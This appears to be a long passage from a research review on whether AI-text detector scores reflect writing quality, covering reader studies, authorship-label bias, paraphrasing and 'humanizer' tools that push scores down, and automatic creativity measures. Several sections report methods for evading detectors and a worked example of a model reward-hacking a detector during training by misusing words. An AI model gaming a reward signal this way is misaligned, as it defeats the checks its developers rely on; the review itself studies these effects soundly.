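Differences between readers could also explain why studies disagree about the quality of machine fiction. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five earlier datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two stories that person would rate higher. They then sorted the readers into two groups using only the features each reader's program relied on most.

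One group turned out to contain mostly lay readers, and the other mostly critics and professional writers. Sentence length, complex syntax, varied vocabulary and readability mattered more for the first group, while variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes of emotional tone mattered more for the second. Literature students were split between the two groups.

The share of comparisons in which readers favoured the machine text varied enormously between datasets:

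| Readers | Human texts | Machine texts | Machine text favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Film synopses by ordinary writers | A small fine-tuned model | 58% |
| Literature students | Five stories from one prompt | Twelve language models | 23% |
| Critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| Critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

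Marco and colleagues attribute much of this to the readers, but the texts were different too. Business students might also have preferred *The New Yorker* to GPT-3.5, so the 2% reflects the magazine and the old models as much as the critics. Studies in which different readers judge the same texts are better evidence that taste matters. Ismayilzada and colleagues ran one such study. Another is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, in which experts and general readers disagreed about ordinary chatbot excerpts.

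One of the 17 features was log-likelihood, the measure of predictability that the oldest detectors used, and it was about equally important for both groups. But the human stories tended to be less predictable than the machine ones in the *New Yorker* dataset and more predictable in the literature students' dataset. Readers mostly preferred the human stories in both, so a score based on predictability would have ranked the preferred stories higher in one dataset and lower in the other.

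### Poems and the belief that a person wrote them

Most readers can't reliably tell machine poems from human ones. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) used five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and the first five that ChatGPT-3.5 produced when told to imitate each poet. Smithsonian Magazine reports that 1,634 people each read ten poems, half of them by the chatbot. They correctly identified whether a person or the chatbot wrote a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the chatbot's poems higher than the poets', including for beauty and rhythm.

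Porter and Machery called machine poetry "indistinguishable" from human poetry in their title. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) shows that the poems were indistinguishable only to the study's readers, most of whom read poetry a few times a year at most. Davis's rule labels a poem machine-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB, and it classifies about 88% of the study's poems correctly. Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, which inflates its accuracy on them, and five of the six human poems it misclassified were sonnets by Shakespeare. Still, it was also right about 85% of the 702 human poems in a separate anthology. The form of the study's poems was therefore a strong signal of their origin, which the readers either missed or misread.

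Davis agrees with Porter and Machery that readers liked the chatbot's poems because they are easier to understand. He considers Whitman's poem far better than the imitation of it, but thinks it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer the cheerful, shallow one.

Later studies have mostly repeated the result on recognition:

- In Marklová, Vinš and colleagues' *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), 126 Czech speakers were right 45.8% of the time about stanzas by poets and by GPT-4.5. A literary background made no difference, although only eight of the readers were professionals.
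- In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates called 54% of the human poems human, and 52% of the machine ones.
- In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 raters labelled 57.5% of human poems AI but only 45% of machine poems.

On average, the Czech readers liked the machine stanzas at least as much as the human ones. But they gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed were machine-written, whoever had written them. Each reader guessed the author before rating the stanza, so the guess could have influenced the rating.

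In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found the same link when readers instead rated each poem before guessing its author. They reanalysed data from 230 people in Porter and Machery's second experiment. For each extra point on the seven-point quality scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human. This held for both chatbot and human-written poems. Readers gave higher ratings to poems they believed were human than to those they believed were AI, and the gap was about as large as the effect of telling other readers who the author was.

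Readers may enjoy a poem more because they suspect a person wrote it, or they may decide a person wrote it because they enjoyed it. Something else, such as a sense that the poem has a purpose, may produce both reactions. Readers may also want their two answers to agree. Having them rate the poem before guessing who wrote it doesn't rule out the possibility that suspicion affects enjoyment, because they can form a suspicion while reading.

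Outside experiments, people also use "AI-generated" as a criticism. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of non-fiction bestsellers. Reviews that suspected AI complained more than the others about shallow content and poor presentation. Some reviewers had specific evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, but others used the phrase as shorthand for generic writing, so they were judging style and quality even though they seemed to be saying how the book was produced.

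### What happens when a label changes and the text doesn't

An experiment can separate the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote a text from the effect of the prose by giving the same text different authorship labels. Haverals and Martin (2026) did this in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of Queneau's versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in the same styles. For each style, readers chose the version they thought matched it better.

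The 556 human participants were split at random into three groups. One group saw no labels, one saw the true labels, and one saw them swapped, so that GPT-4's version appeared under Queneau's name. Thirteen language models did the same task. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
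| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the machine's versions. Correct labels removed that preference, and swapped labels increased it. The labels' effect was about two and a half times as large in the language models, and all 13 models were more biased than the human average.

The 13.7-point bias among people may overstate the effect of the word "human", because the label also named Queneau. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only with language models as judges. The judges also chose the better match for a style, which isn't quite the same as the better piece of writing.

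One exercise required writing without the letter "e", a rule that anyone could check. Queneau's version followed it in translation, while GPT-4's broke it nine times. The language models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64% of the time when it was labelled as Queneau's. Among people, the share fell from 39% to 18%. There were only about 30 people in each group, so that drop may be chance, but people clearly chose the faulty version less often than the models did when it carried Queneau's name.

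In a second experiment, 14 models compared each other's versions with Queneau's. When the labels were swapped, models changed their preference in 32.5% of cases, and often changed their reasons too. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science fiction version when it was labelled as his, but dismissed the same words as excessive when it was labelled as AI-written. When a model argued both times about which text had followed the rules, it switched the text it favoured on that point in 30% of pairs, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity.

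Labels also lower ratings of ordinary creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans describe 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Participants rated writing lower when they believed a model had written or helped write it, largely because it seemed less authentic. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* puts the average drop at 6.2%. The researchers described the AI in more human terms and presented the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the drop.

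An AI label may change readers' behaviour less than their ratings. Martin Abel gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story, but they spent as long reading it and would pay as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

### Why judges should rate before they see a score

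None of these experiments used a detector score as the label. But "96% AI" at the top of a manuscript means much the same to a judge as "AI-generated", so it probably has a similar effect on ratings. If it does, any correlation later found between scores and ratings will exist partly because the judges saw the scores.

Suppose 200 stories have a mean rating of 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a detector flags half of them for reasons unrelated to quality. If the judges see the flags and mark those stories down by 6.2%, the flagged stories average 5.63. The correlation between flag and rating is then about −0.18, which would usually be statistically significant with 200 stories. A researcher could report that the detector had picked out the weaker stories, even though the judges rated them lower only because they were flagged.

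A blind design prevents this by hiding the score and the source from the judges until they have finished rating. Haverals and Martin's unlabelled condition is a good example. Participants saw versions called A and B in random order, and neither the instructions nor the page mentioned AI. The readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* also judged blind, so its correlations may have other explanations, but the readers weren't reacting to a detector's score. Blinding matters even more when the judge is a language model, and it then means leaving the score and the author out of the prompt.

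Readers can often recognise machine-written fiction even when it is unlabelled. The experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study knew nothing about the sources but still identified 94% of them, so their low ratings for machine stories may include some of the penalty that a label would have caused. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking readers to guess authorship only after the last story. If they ask after each one, readers know from the second story on that a machine may have written some of them.

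Statistically adjusting ratings for readers' guesses about who wrote a story may also remove some of the real difference in quality, because Chen and colleagues' results suggest that readers may decide a story is human partly because it is good. A better way to measure the effect of a score is to show it to a random half of the judges and compare their ratings with the other half's. If all the judges have already seen the scores, the simplest remedy is to have new judges rate the same stories without seeing the scores.

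## What happens to the writing when the score is pushed down

If a low AI-likelihood score were a sign of good writing, lowering a text's score should improve the text. Rewriting a text until its score falls and then checking what else has changed tests this more directly than correlating scores with ratings. The two experiments that changed the model itself had conflicting results. Experts liked the excerpts after fine-tuning on one author's books in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, but Anand and colleagues got slightly worse prose when they suppressed the assistant style. Most other experiments start from finished machine-written text, and few include anyone's opinion of the result.

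### Paraphrasing and commercial rewriting

In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues built a model that paraphrased machine-written text, and the detectors of the time mostly missed the paraphrased versions. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues had similar success with repeated paraphrasing. According to *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), this early work pushed detectors' accuracy close to chance. *ARB* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence called retrieval, in which the company running a model stores its outputs and searches them for a close match to a suspicious text. Retrieval compares meaning rather than style, so it can work even when most of the words have changed.

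The old paraphraser does little against current detectors. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) applied it to 100 stories by Claude Opus 5, and Pangram 4's average score fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. A language model's rating of the stories' coherence, also from 0 to 1, fell from 1.00 to 0.92. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, rewriting often strengthened the machine signal because it made the vocabulary more varied.

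Heavier rewriting has a larger effect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that it cut one trained detector's catch rate from 99.5% to 67.5%, although many scores fell only to the uncertain middle of the scale. The experiment measured only detection.

*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) audited 19 paraphrasing and rewriting tools and sorted them into three tiers by how well the output read. GPT-4o then compared passages before and after rewriting and chose the more fluent and coherent version. It chose the rewritten one 26% of the time for the best tier, 15% for the middle tier and 3% for the worst. These figures would be near 50% if rewriting had left fluency unchanged.

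GPT-4o may prefer untouched chatbot prose, and all three researchers work for Pangram, which has a commercial reason to find fault with such tools. But some of the damage was obvious, such as the invented citations and strings of question marks that a few tools inserted. Masrour and colleagues judged meaning only by reading samples, and they didn't report how length changed.

In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked meaning more strictly but didn't rate quality. They compared the output of 11 commercial tools with the machine-written originals to see whether numbers, names and passages in quotation marks had survived. Twenty of the originals contained at least one of these, and each tool changed or dropped something in 35% to 65% of them. The automatic checker raised some false alarms and missed some real changes. One rewrite turned advice to rest two or three days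 before an event into advice to take it easy the day before.

No tool kept more than 4 of the 15 quoted passages word for word. Most of the passages were sample phrases in articles and templates, where rewording does little harm. But most quoted text in a short story is dialogue, so a tool that behaved the same way would rewrite most of what the characters say.

The tools that lowered scores most did not reliably damage the text most. Across the 11 tools, the rank correlation between the share of details kept and how human commercial detectors rated the text was −0.46, with a confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08. The two tools that lowered scores least still altered details in 45% and 55% of the documents.

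Wang and colleagues also found that making prose worse can lower its score. They had two recent models rewrite 38 passages of American government prose as a caricature of chatbot style, making them vaguer, more hedged and longer. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT then tended to score the caricatures as more human than the originals, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, where 0.5 is chance. Nobody rated the passages for quality, but I doubt many editors would think the changes improved them.

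### Imitating named authors

The study with the largest drops in score also gives the least information about the writing. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) had a chatbot rewrite 991 machine-written answers to everyday questions, on subjects like wine pairing and budgeting, in the style of 55 named authors. The median score on QuillBot's detector fell from 100% to 0%, and the mean from 67.9% to 11.2%.

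Ameen and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the rewrites or whether they kept the original meaning. The median length rose from 92 words to 428. If an answer about which wine to serve with fish becomes an essay four times as long, it is a different piece of writing, and its score can't show whether the original improved. Some rewrites also copied phrases from a sample of the author's work. The average score was 1.5% when more than a fifth of a rewrite's five-word sequences came from the sample, but it was still only 15.2% when less than 5% did, so copying explains only part of the fall.

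The results also varied by author. For ten authors, every imitation scored 0%, while for six others the average stayed above 50%, reaching 73.8% for Maria Popova. If the score measured quality, Popova's style would be far worse than the styles of those ten authors. Ameen and colleagues suggest instead that the detector may treat measured, explanatory prose as machine-like no matter who writes it. They didn't test this by scoring the imitated authors' own work.

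Karr and colleagues put academic abstracts through a commercial rewriting tool, after which Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of those that a model had written or edited. The average length rose from 180 words to 229, and the share of distinct words fell from 0.70 to about 0.61, partly because longer texts repeat more words. This study also did not assess quality or scientific meaning.

For the recent abstracts, the rank correlation between the two detectors' scores also fell, from 0.74 to 0.19. If both scores were good measures of quality, they should still have ranked the abstracts similarly, although some of the drop is unavoidable when nearly all the scores are close to zero.

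### Rewriting in measured steps

Zheng (2026), in *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?*, rewrote machine-written Chinese social media posts, news and academic abstracts at different strengths. The average score on one detector fell from 0.985 for the originals to 0.703 at the weakest setting and 0.072 at the strongest. Four native speakers rated rewrites of 100 passages at the two strongest settings, without knowing which setting had produced them.

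| | Second-strongest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Average detector score | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Seems human-written (1–5) | 3.54 | 3.96 |
| Fluency (1–5) | 4.02 | 3.81 |
| Keeps the original content (1–5) | 4.08 | 3.68 |
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.72 |

As the score fell, the text seemed more human to readers but also less fluent, less faithful and slightly worse overall. The drop in overall quality could be due to chance, but the drop in faithfulness probably isn't. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning fell only from 0.935 to 0.928 despite that loss of faithfulness, so studies that rely on such measures may miss a lot of damage.

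The readers didn't rate the originals, so nobody knows whether the much larger fall from 0.985 to 0.124 helped or hurt the writing. Zheng didn't report changes in length.

Zheng also tested versions of the rewriting model with parts missing. One version, without the part that tied the output to the original, produced text that the detector scored at 0.016, almost the same as the 0.015 for real human text. But that text was badly damaged, with a perplexity of 132.7, against 16.5 for the human text, and much of the original content missing.

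For fiction, Dhingra and Pruthi tested a stronger form of evasion at three settings. Pangram 4's average score fell from 1.00 to 0.58, 0.28 and 0.06, while coherence, as rated by a language model, fell from 1.00 to 0.99, 0.96 and 0.89. The typical length stayed at about 530 words. A coherent story can still be dull, but Dhingra and Pruthi didn't rely on the model's ratings of other qualities because it scored rough or fragmented stories above well-constructed ones.

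Their comparison groups show that an editor can't tell from a low score alone whether a story makes sense. Stories stitched together from human fragments scored 0.10, with a coherence of 0.14, and stories straight from a base model scored 0.11, with a coherence of 0.07. Both groups were mostly incoherent, while the stories that scored 0.06 mostly made sense.

### A detector as a reward for creative writing

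In reinforcement learning, a model writes something, receives a reward and adjusts itself to earn more. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu et al., 2025) used an adversarially trained detector to supply the reward, and the writing improved a great deal. The detector distinguished good Chinese greetings from bad ones, not human writing from machine writing, so the result isn't evidence that training against an AI detector produces better prose.

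Wei and colleagues used a language model, the detector, to label greetings as good or bad. A typical greeting, in English translation, is "May your surgery be as gentle and smooth as a spring breeze". A second model, the generator, wrote deliberately bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad. The generator revised its strategy when the detector was right, and the detector revised its own when it was wrong. Wei and colleagues also corrected the detector using greetings with known labels. They then tested it on 2,000 greetings, which they had classed as good or bad by how often people clicked on or copied them. The detector labelled 85.5% of them correctly.

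The researchers trained a small model using the detector's output, 0 or 1, as the reward. A pool of 22 trained evaluators rated greetings from 1 to 3 for language, creativity, emotional resonance, cultural fit and richness of content. The share of greetings with a weighted average of at least 2 rose from 57.6% to 95.0% for common occasions such as New Year, and from 53.8% to 92.4% for less common ones such as buying a car. The average creativity rating rose from 1.96 to 2.65.

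The detector's approval rates for the trained model's greetings were 96.6% and 93.4%, very close to the evaluators' figures, so on average its judgements still matched people's after training. This is good evidence for using a judgement of quality as the reward when training a model, at least for texts a sentence or two long. Wei and colleagues never used AI-likelihood scores, so their result isn't evidence about those.

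Rewards from real AI detectors have improved the writing less. In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a rewriting model's success rate against one detector fell from 0.86 to 0.19 when a different detector supplied the reward. The training texts changed too, but the result suggests the model had mainly learned one detector's weaknesses. Masrour and colleagues trained a rewriter on examples that had evaded their own detector, and GPT-4o preferred the rewriter's versions to the originals only 14% of the time.

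Zheng's experiment is a partial exception. The detector's score was a minor part of the reward, and training mainly aimed to reproduce human text. Without the score, perplexity rose from 21.2 to 26.1, further from the human level, and similarity to the original fell slightly. A detector may therefore help a little when something else keeps the text readable, although no readers compared the two versions.

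### Why the score stops tracking quality

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) note in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* that models trained by reinforcement learning often exploit unintended loopholes in the reward. A hypothetical detector shows how this could happen with prose. It adds a point for each stock phrase on a page and subtracts one for each misused word, because the human pages it learned from contained a few misused words and the chatbot pages almost none. Editors in this example score each page out of 10, starting at 9 and taking off half a point for each stock phrase and a full point for each misused word.

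| Page | Stock phrases | Misused words | Detector's points | Editors' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human page | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Model before training | 8 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Early in training | 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Midway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Late in training | 0 | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| End of training | 0 | 6 | −6 | 3 |

At first, a lower score means better writing, because the model can earn its reward by cutting stock phrases. Once those are gone, the model starts misusing words, which is the only way left to lower the score. By the end of training, the detector rates the model's page as more human than the one a person wrote, but the editors rate it worse than the page the model wrote before training.

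*Humanizing the Machine* (2024) builds the same idea into its mathematics by assuming that human text doesn't get the best possible score, because a detector overfits the most apparent differences between human and machine writing. A model that is continually optimized for a better score can therefore overshoot human writing and differ from it in the opposite direction.

Stopping at the typical human score wouldn't solve the problem. A page with five stock phrases and five misused words also gets 0 points, and the editors would give it 1.5. To stop at the best page, the developer would have to ask the editors.

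### Detectors retrained on rewritten text

Detector makers can train on rewritten text, which works fairly well against the kinds of rewriting they have collected. Masrour and colleagues trained one detector with a small amount of rewritten text and one without, then tested both on student essays.

| | Trained without rewritten text | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten machine essays caught at the default threshold | 73.1% | 97.5% |
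| Human essays wrongly flagged at the default threshold | 0.27% | 3.4% |
| Rewritten machine essays caught when 5% of human essays are flagged | 95.7% | 98.3% |

Much of the large improvement at the default threshold came from flagging more essays of every kind. When both detectors flagged 5% of human essays, the gain was under three percentage points. At the default threshold, the retrained detector also caught 93.2% of texts from the rewriter trained against it. However, this was only one round of attack, and an opponent could train the rewriter again.

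Older countermeasures haven't worked well. RADAR, the 2023 detector trained against a paraphraser, had an AUROC of only 0.65 when Wang and colleagues tested it on rewritten government prose. A general-purpose model reached 0.86 on the same texts, but at its ordinary threshold it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

Results for current commercial detectors differ greatly. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram labelled 44.6% of rewritten machine reviews "AI" and another 48.2% "Mixed", so only about 7% passed as human. GPTZero labelled 86.7% of the same reviews "AI", but it also flagged 65.6% of human-written reviews that a model had polished and a tool had then rewritten. In Karr and colleagues' test, nearly everything passed. The choice of rewriting tool probably matters a great deal.

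Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) say in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* that Pangram 4 withstands attacks better than Pangram 3. Even so, Pangram 4 gave Dhingra and Pruthi's stories an average score of 0.06.

Better retraining would make the score a better guide to whether a machine wrote a text, but not to the text's quality. If a tool badly rewrites a machine-written story, the old detector may score the result at 3% and the retrained one may score the same text at 97%. Masrour and colleagues also ran human essays through the rewriting tools and kept them labeled "human", so that the detector would learn to ignore the effects of rewriting. They used only the best tools, but GPT-4o had preferred the original to those tools' versions about three-quarters of the time. A detector that learns this well will give a person's essay a low score both before and after a tool has made it worse.

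## Other automatic measures of style and creativity

Detectors learn from texts labelled by who or what wrote them. Other programs try to measure quality or originality more directly, and some match human judgement better than detector scores do. But much of the evidence for these programs comes from collections that mix human and machine writing, and their advantage over detectors is smaller or less certain in tests that don't mix the two.

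### Writing quality reward models

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish* describes a small language model that scores the writing in a passage from 1 to 10. Professional writers edited 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, making about eight edits in each to remove problems such as clichés, purple prose and needless explanation. Both versions of each paragraph had quality scores. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained the model on 1,000 of these pairs to pick the edited version and predict the scores. Because the edits put human phrases into machine prose, the model may have learned some of the same cues as an AI detector, but it also had to learn which phrases the writers thought were worth changing.

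The researchers tested it on 4,729 pairs of texts in which people had judged one text to be better written. They also tested two general-purpose models and Pangram, counting the text with the lower AI-likelihood score as Pangram's choice. The table gives the share of pairs in which each program's choice matched the human judgment. Random guessing would match in 50% of pairs.

| Texts in each pair | Reward model | Pangram | GPT-4o | o3 |
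|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human, one machine | 99.8% | 100% | 7.5% | 67.7% |
| Long stories, human and machine | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% | 85.4% |
| Machine paragraphs, some edited by experts | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% | 41.4% |
| Both human | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Both machine, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% | 59.6% |
| Average of the five | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% | 64.3% |

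Pangram's average of 65% depends heavily on the first row, where it only had to identify the machine text. Without that row, its average is 56% and the reward model's is 68%. Pangram did no better than chance on the fourth row, which matters most to an editor choosing between two human authors. The reward model's 67% is less reliable than it looks, because seven other versions, built from a larger model and the same edits, got between 36% and 54% on the human pairs.

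Nine professional writers also ranked different versions of 100 machine-written drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. For each draft, the reward model had picked the best of 20 automatic revisions. The writers gave its picks an average rank of 1.58 out of 3, compared with 2.09 for a randomly chosen revision and 2.26 for the original draft. A small difference between two stories' scores is weak evidence that one is better, because when two versions' scores differed by half a point or less, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the gap was over three points.

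Saakyan and colleagues found that the reward model's score was associated with creative phrases in the dataset where Pangram's score was not. The odds ratio was 1.30 for creativity and 1.33 for fit with the context. An odds ratio of 1.30 would raise a 4% chance that a phrase is creative to about 5%.

But the reward model had an easier test because human and machine passages were pooled. Its coefficient was 0.26. If its scores were in standard deviations, as in the paper's other regressions, a program that only distinguished human from machine passages would get about 0.3. The pairs of human texts in the table are better evidence of the reward model's advantage.

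A later version of the reward model was trained on labels that again depended partly on who wrote the text. The added training data included 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each labelled 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each labelled 7.5. These labels were based on the writers' standing rather than on ratings of each paragraph. The new version gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, which partly reflects this training.

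### N-gram novelty and the Creativity Index

An n-gram is a run of *n* words. N-gram novelty measures how rare a text's runs of words are in a huge collection of earlier writing. For each word, the program finds the longest run of words just before it that also occurs in the collection, then counts how often the same word follows:

$$P(w_i\mid w_{<i})=\frac{\text{count of the run followed by } w_i}{\text{count of the run}}$$

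Saakyan and colleagues measured a phrase's novelty by its perplexity, which they calculated from word probabilities in collections of 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens. If "waited for the" occurs 1,000 times and "kettle" follows it five times, the probability of "kettle" is 0.005. Each standard deviation increase in novelty multiplied the odds that a professional writer called the phrase creative by 1.96, which would raise a 4% chance to about 7.5%. The regression controlled for who or what wrote the passage, so the difference between human and machine writing doesn't explain the result.

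Writers judged only about 9% of the most novel quarter of phrases to be creative. Creative phrases were rare everywhere, so a low rate was to be expected, and 9% is still roughly twice the rate for a typical human passage. N-gram novelty could help an editor find phrases worth a second look, but most of them would be merely odd. The measure also misses plain phrases such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for portraying an emotionally absent partner.

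More novel phrases fitted their context less well than others in passages by the open models OLMo and OLMo 2, but just as well in human passages. GPT-5 produced an extreme example when a character "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Training a model to maximise n-gram novelty could therefore produce many phrases that don't fit their context.

The Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, introduced, applies the same idea to whole texts. For a minimum length *L*, it finds the share of words that don't belong to any run of at least *L* words in the collection. It then adds up these shares over a range of lengths:

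$$\text{CI}(x)=\sum_{L=a}^{b}\text{uniq}(x,L)$$

The gap between two sentences' scores can depend on which run lengths are averaged. Consider two invented sentences, "She filled the kettle and waited for it to boil" and "She filled the kettle and waited for her mother's ghost to boil". Suppose the collection contains "she filled the kettle and waited" and "and waited for it to boil" but no other matching run of five or more words. At lengths of 5 and 6, no words in the first sentence count as unique, while half of those in the second do. At 7 and above, every word in both sentences counts. Averaged over lengths 5 to 7, the sentences score 0.33 and 0.67. Over lengths 5 to 11, they score 0.71 and 0.86, so the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.14.

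Real texts show the same effect. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 150 human film synopses with 150 machine ones. With one reference collection, the human and machine averages were 0.48 and 0.26 when the index used only five-word runs, but 0.87 and 0.78 when it used runs of 5 to 11 words. Summaries of the same films by different people also scored differently, from 0.65 to 0.72 depending on the website. The index therefore measures wording more than plot originality.

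In the earlier paper, Ximing Lu and colleagues found that professional and historical authors scored 66.2% higher on average than language models. They compared groups of writers and did not check individual scores against readers' ratings. Some of their results suggest that the index responds to more than creativity. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, and classics scored higher than modern young adult fiction, perhaps because older English has fewer matches on the web. Lu and colleagues also used the index as an AI detector, and it outperformed DetectGPT, so the gap between authors and models is weak evidence that the index measures creativity.

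The effect of post-training on novelty is also unsettled. In Ximing Lu and colleagues' tests, post-training lowered the index by 30.1%, meaning that the chat models reused more existing phrases than their base models. Anand and colleagues tested mostly newer models and found the opposite, that post-trained prose had shorter matches with existing text. Different models, collections or matching rules could explain the conflict, but "AI writing is less novel" is still a poor general rule.

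### Automatic measures against readers' ratings

Tutone and colleagues tested several of these measures against ratings from 115 people, most of them not literary experts. Across 200 human and machine stories, the Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity and no more than 0.11 with any other rated quality. Most correlations for the other measures were between −0.2 and 0.2.

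The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between ratings of elaboration and a measure of repetitive sentence structure. The researchers computed this measure by replacing each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and compressing the result like a computer file. The more the file shrinks, the more repetitive the grammar. Longer texts usually compress better, and readers may find longer stories more elaborate, so length could explain some of this correlation.

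These near-zero correlations are good evidence against using any of the measures as a substitute for readers, but they probably understate the true correlations because each story had only 2.2 ratings on average. If two readers' ratings of the same story correlate at 0.2, even a perfect measure of readers' general opinion would correlate at only about 0.6 with the average rating, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.18.

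Translation may have weakened the correlations further. The stories were available in English and Italian, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers. If most of them read the Italian versions, they were judging different wording from the English text. Gemini translated all the human stories, which may also have made their style more machine-like.

### Annotated slop

"Slop" commonly means low-quality AI text. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it, and sorted their answers into seven kinds of problem. Professional copy editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, judged whether each was slop, and marked the passages that had these problems. The researchers told the editors that a text isn't slop just because they recognise it as AI-written.

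The table shows how well three editors agreed on whether a text had each problem. The statistic is Gwet's AC1, which is interpreted like kappa but is more reliable when labels are very common or very rare.

| Category | Typical problem | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Errors or invented details | 0.75 |
| Bias | A missing or unsuitable point of view | 0.73 |
| Density | Many words with little content | 0.55 |
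| Coherence | Ideas that are hard to follow | 0.51 |
| Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the task | 0.24 |
| Tone | Wordy, unnatural or overly formal language | 0.24 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 |

The editors often marked the same places. For each pair, 64% to 80% of one editor's marked text overlapped with the other's. But they hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall, with kappas from −0.12 to 0.11. Relevance, density and tone were the strongest predictors of an editor's verdict, and the editors agreed poorly on two of the three. An editor's comment that a paragraph is padded is therefore more reliable than a verdict that the whole piece is slop.

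Programs reproduced these verdicts poorly. GPT-5, given the same guide, labeled 8% of the texts slop, while the editors labeled about a third that way. A classifier that used only sentence structure did best among the automatic measures, with an AUROC of 0.68. None of the texts were fiction, and some categories would need changing for it, because an invented quotation is a serious fault in a news article but normal in a novel.

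The narrative features in *StoryScope* suit fiction better, but Russell and colleagues tested whether they indicate who wrote a story, not how good it is.

### Language models as judges

A language model can rate stories, but its ratings may mainly reflect how much a story resembles its own writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, GPT-4o agreed with people on only 7.5% of the pairs that compared human with machine writing, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 gave every machine story 5 out of 5 for creativity, while readers gave the machine stories an average of 3.27 and the human ones 3.16. Among the human stories alone, the model's ratings had a rank correlation with readers' of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

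Models do better at finding particular phrases. Saakyan and colleagues gave several models the passages that the professional writers had marked and asked them to find the novel expressions. Given a few examples, GPT-5 had an F1 of about 41%, compared with 9.6% for randomly chosen phrases. Its F1 was only 13.5% for expressions that didn't fit their context, compared with 2.3% for random choice, so it would be a poor copy editor. A perfect score was out of reach on either task because the writers often disagreed with each other.

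The number of novel expressions GPT-5 found also predicted which of two imitations of a famous author experts would prefer (odds ratio 1.88). The Creativity Index was a slightly weaker predictor on the same pairs (1.66), and the number of ill-fitting expressions did not predict preference. But each pair contained one human and one machine imitation, so the novelty count and the index may have predicted preference partly by distinguishing human from machine text. When the public chose between two machine texts, the odds ratio for novelty fell to 1.24 and was no longer clearly different from 1. The change from expert to public readers may also have contributed to this drop.

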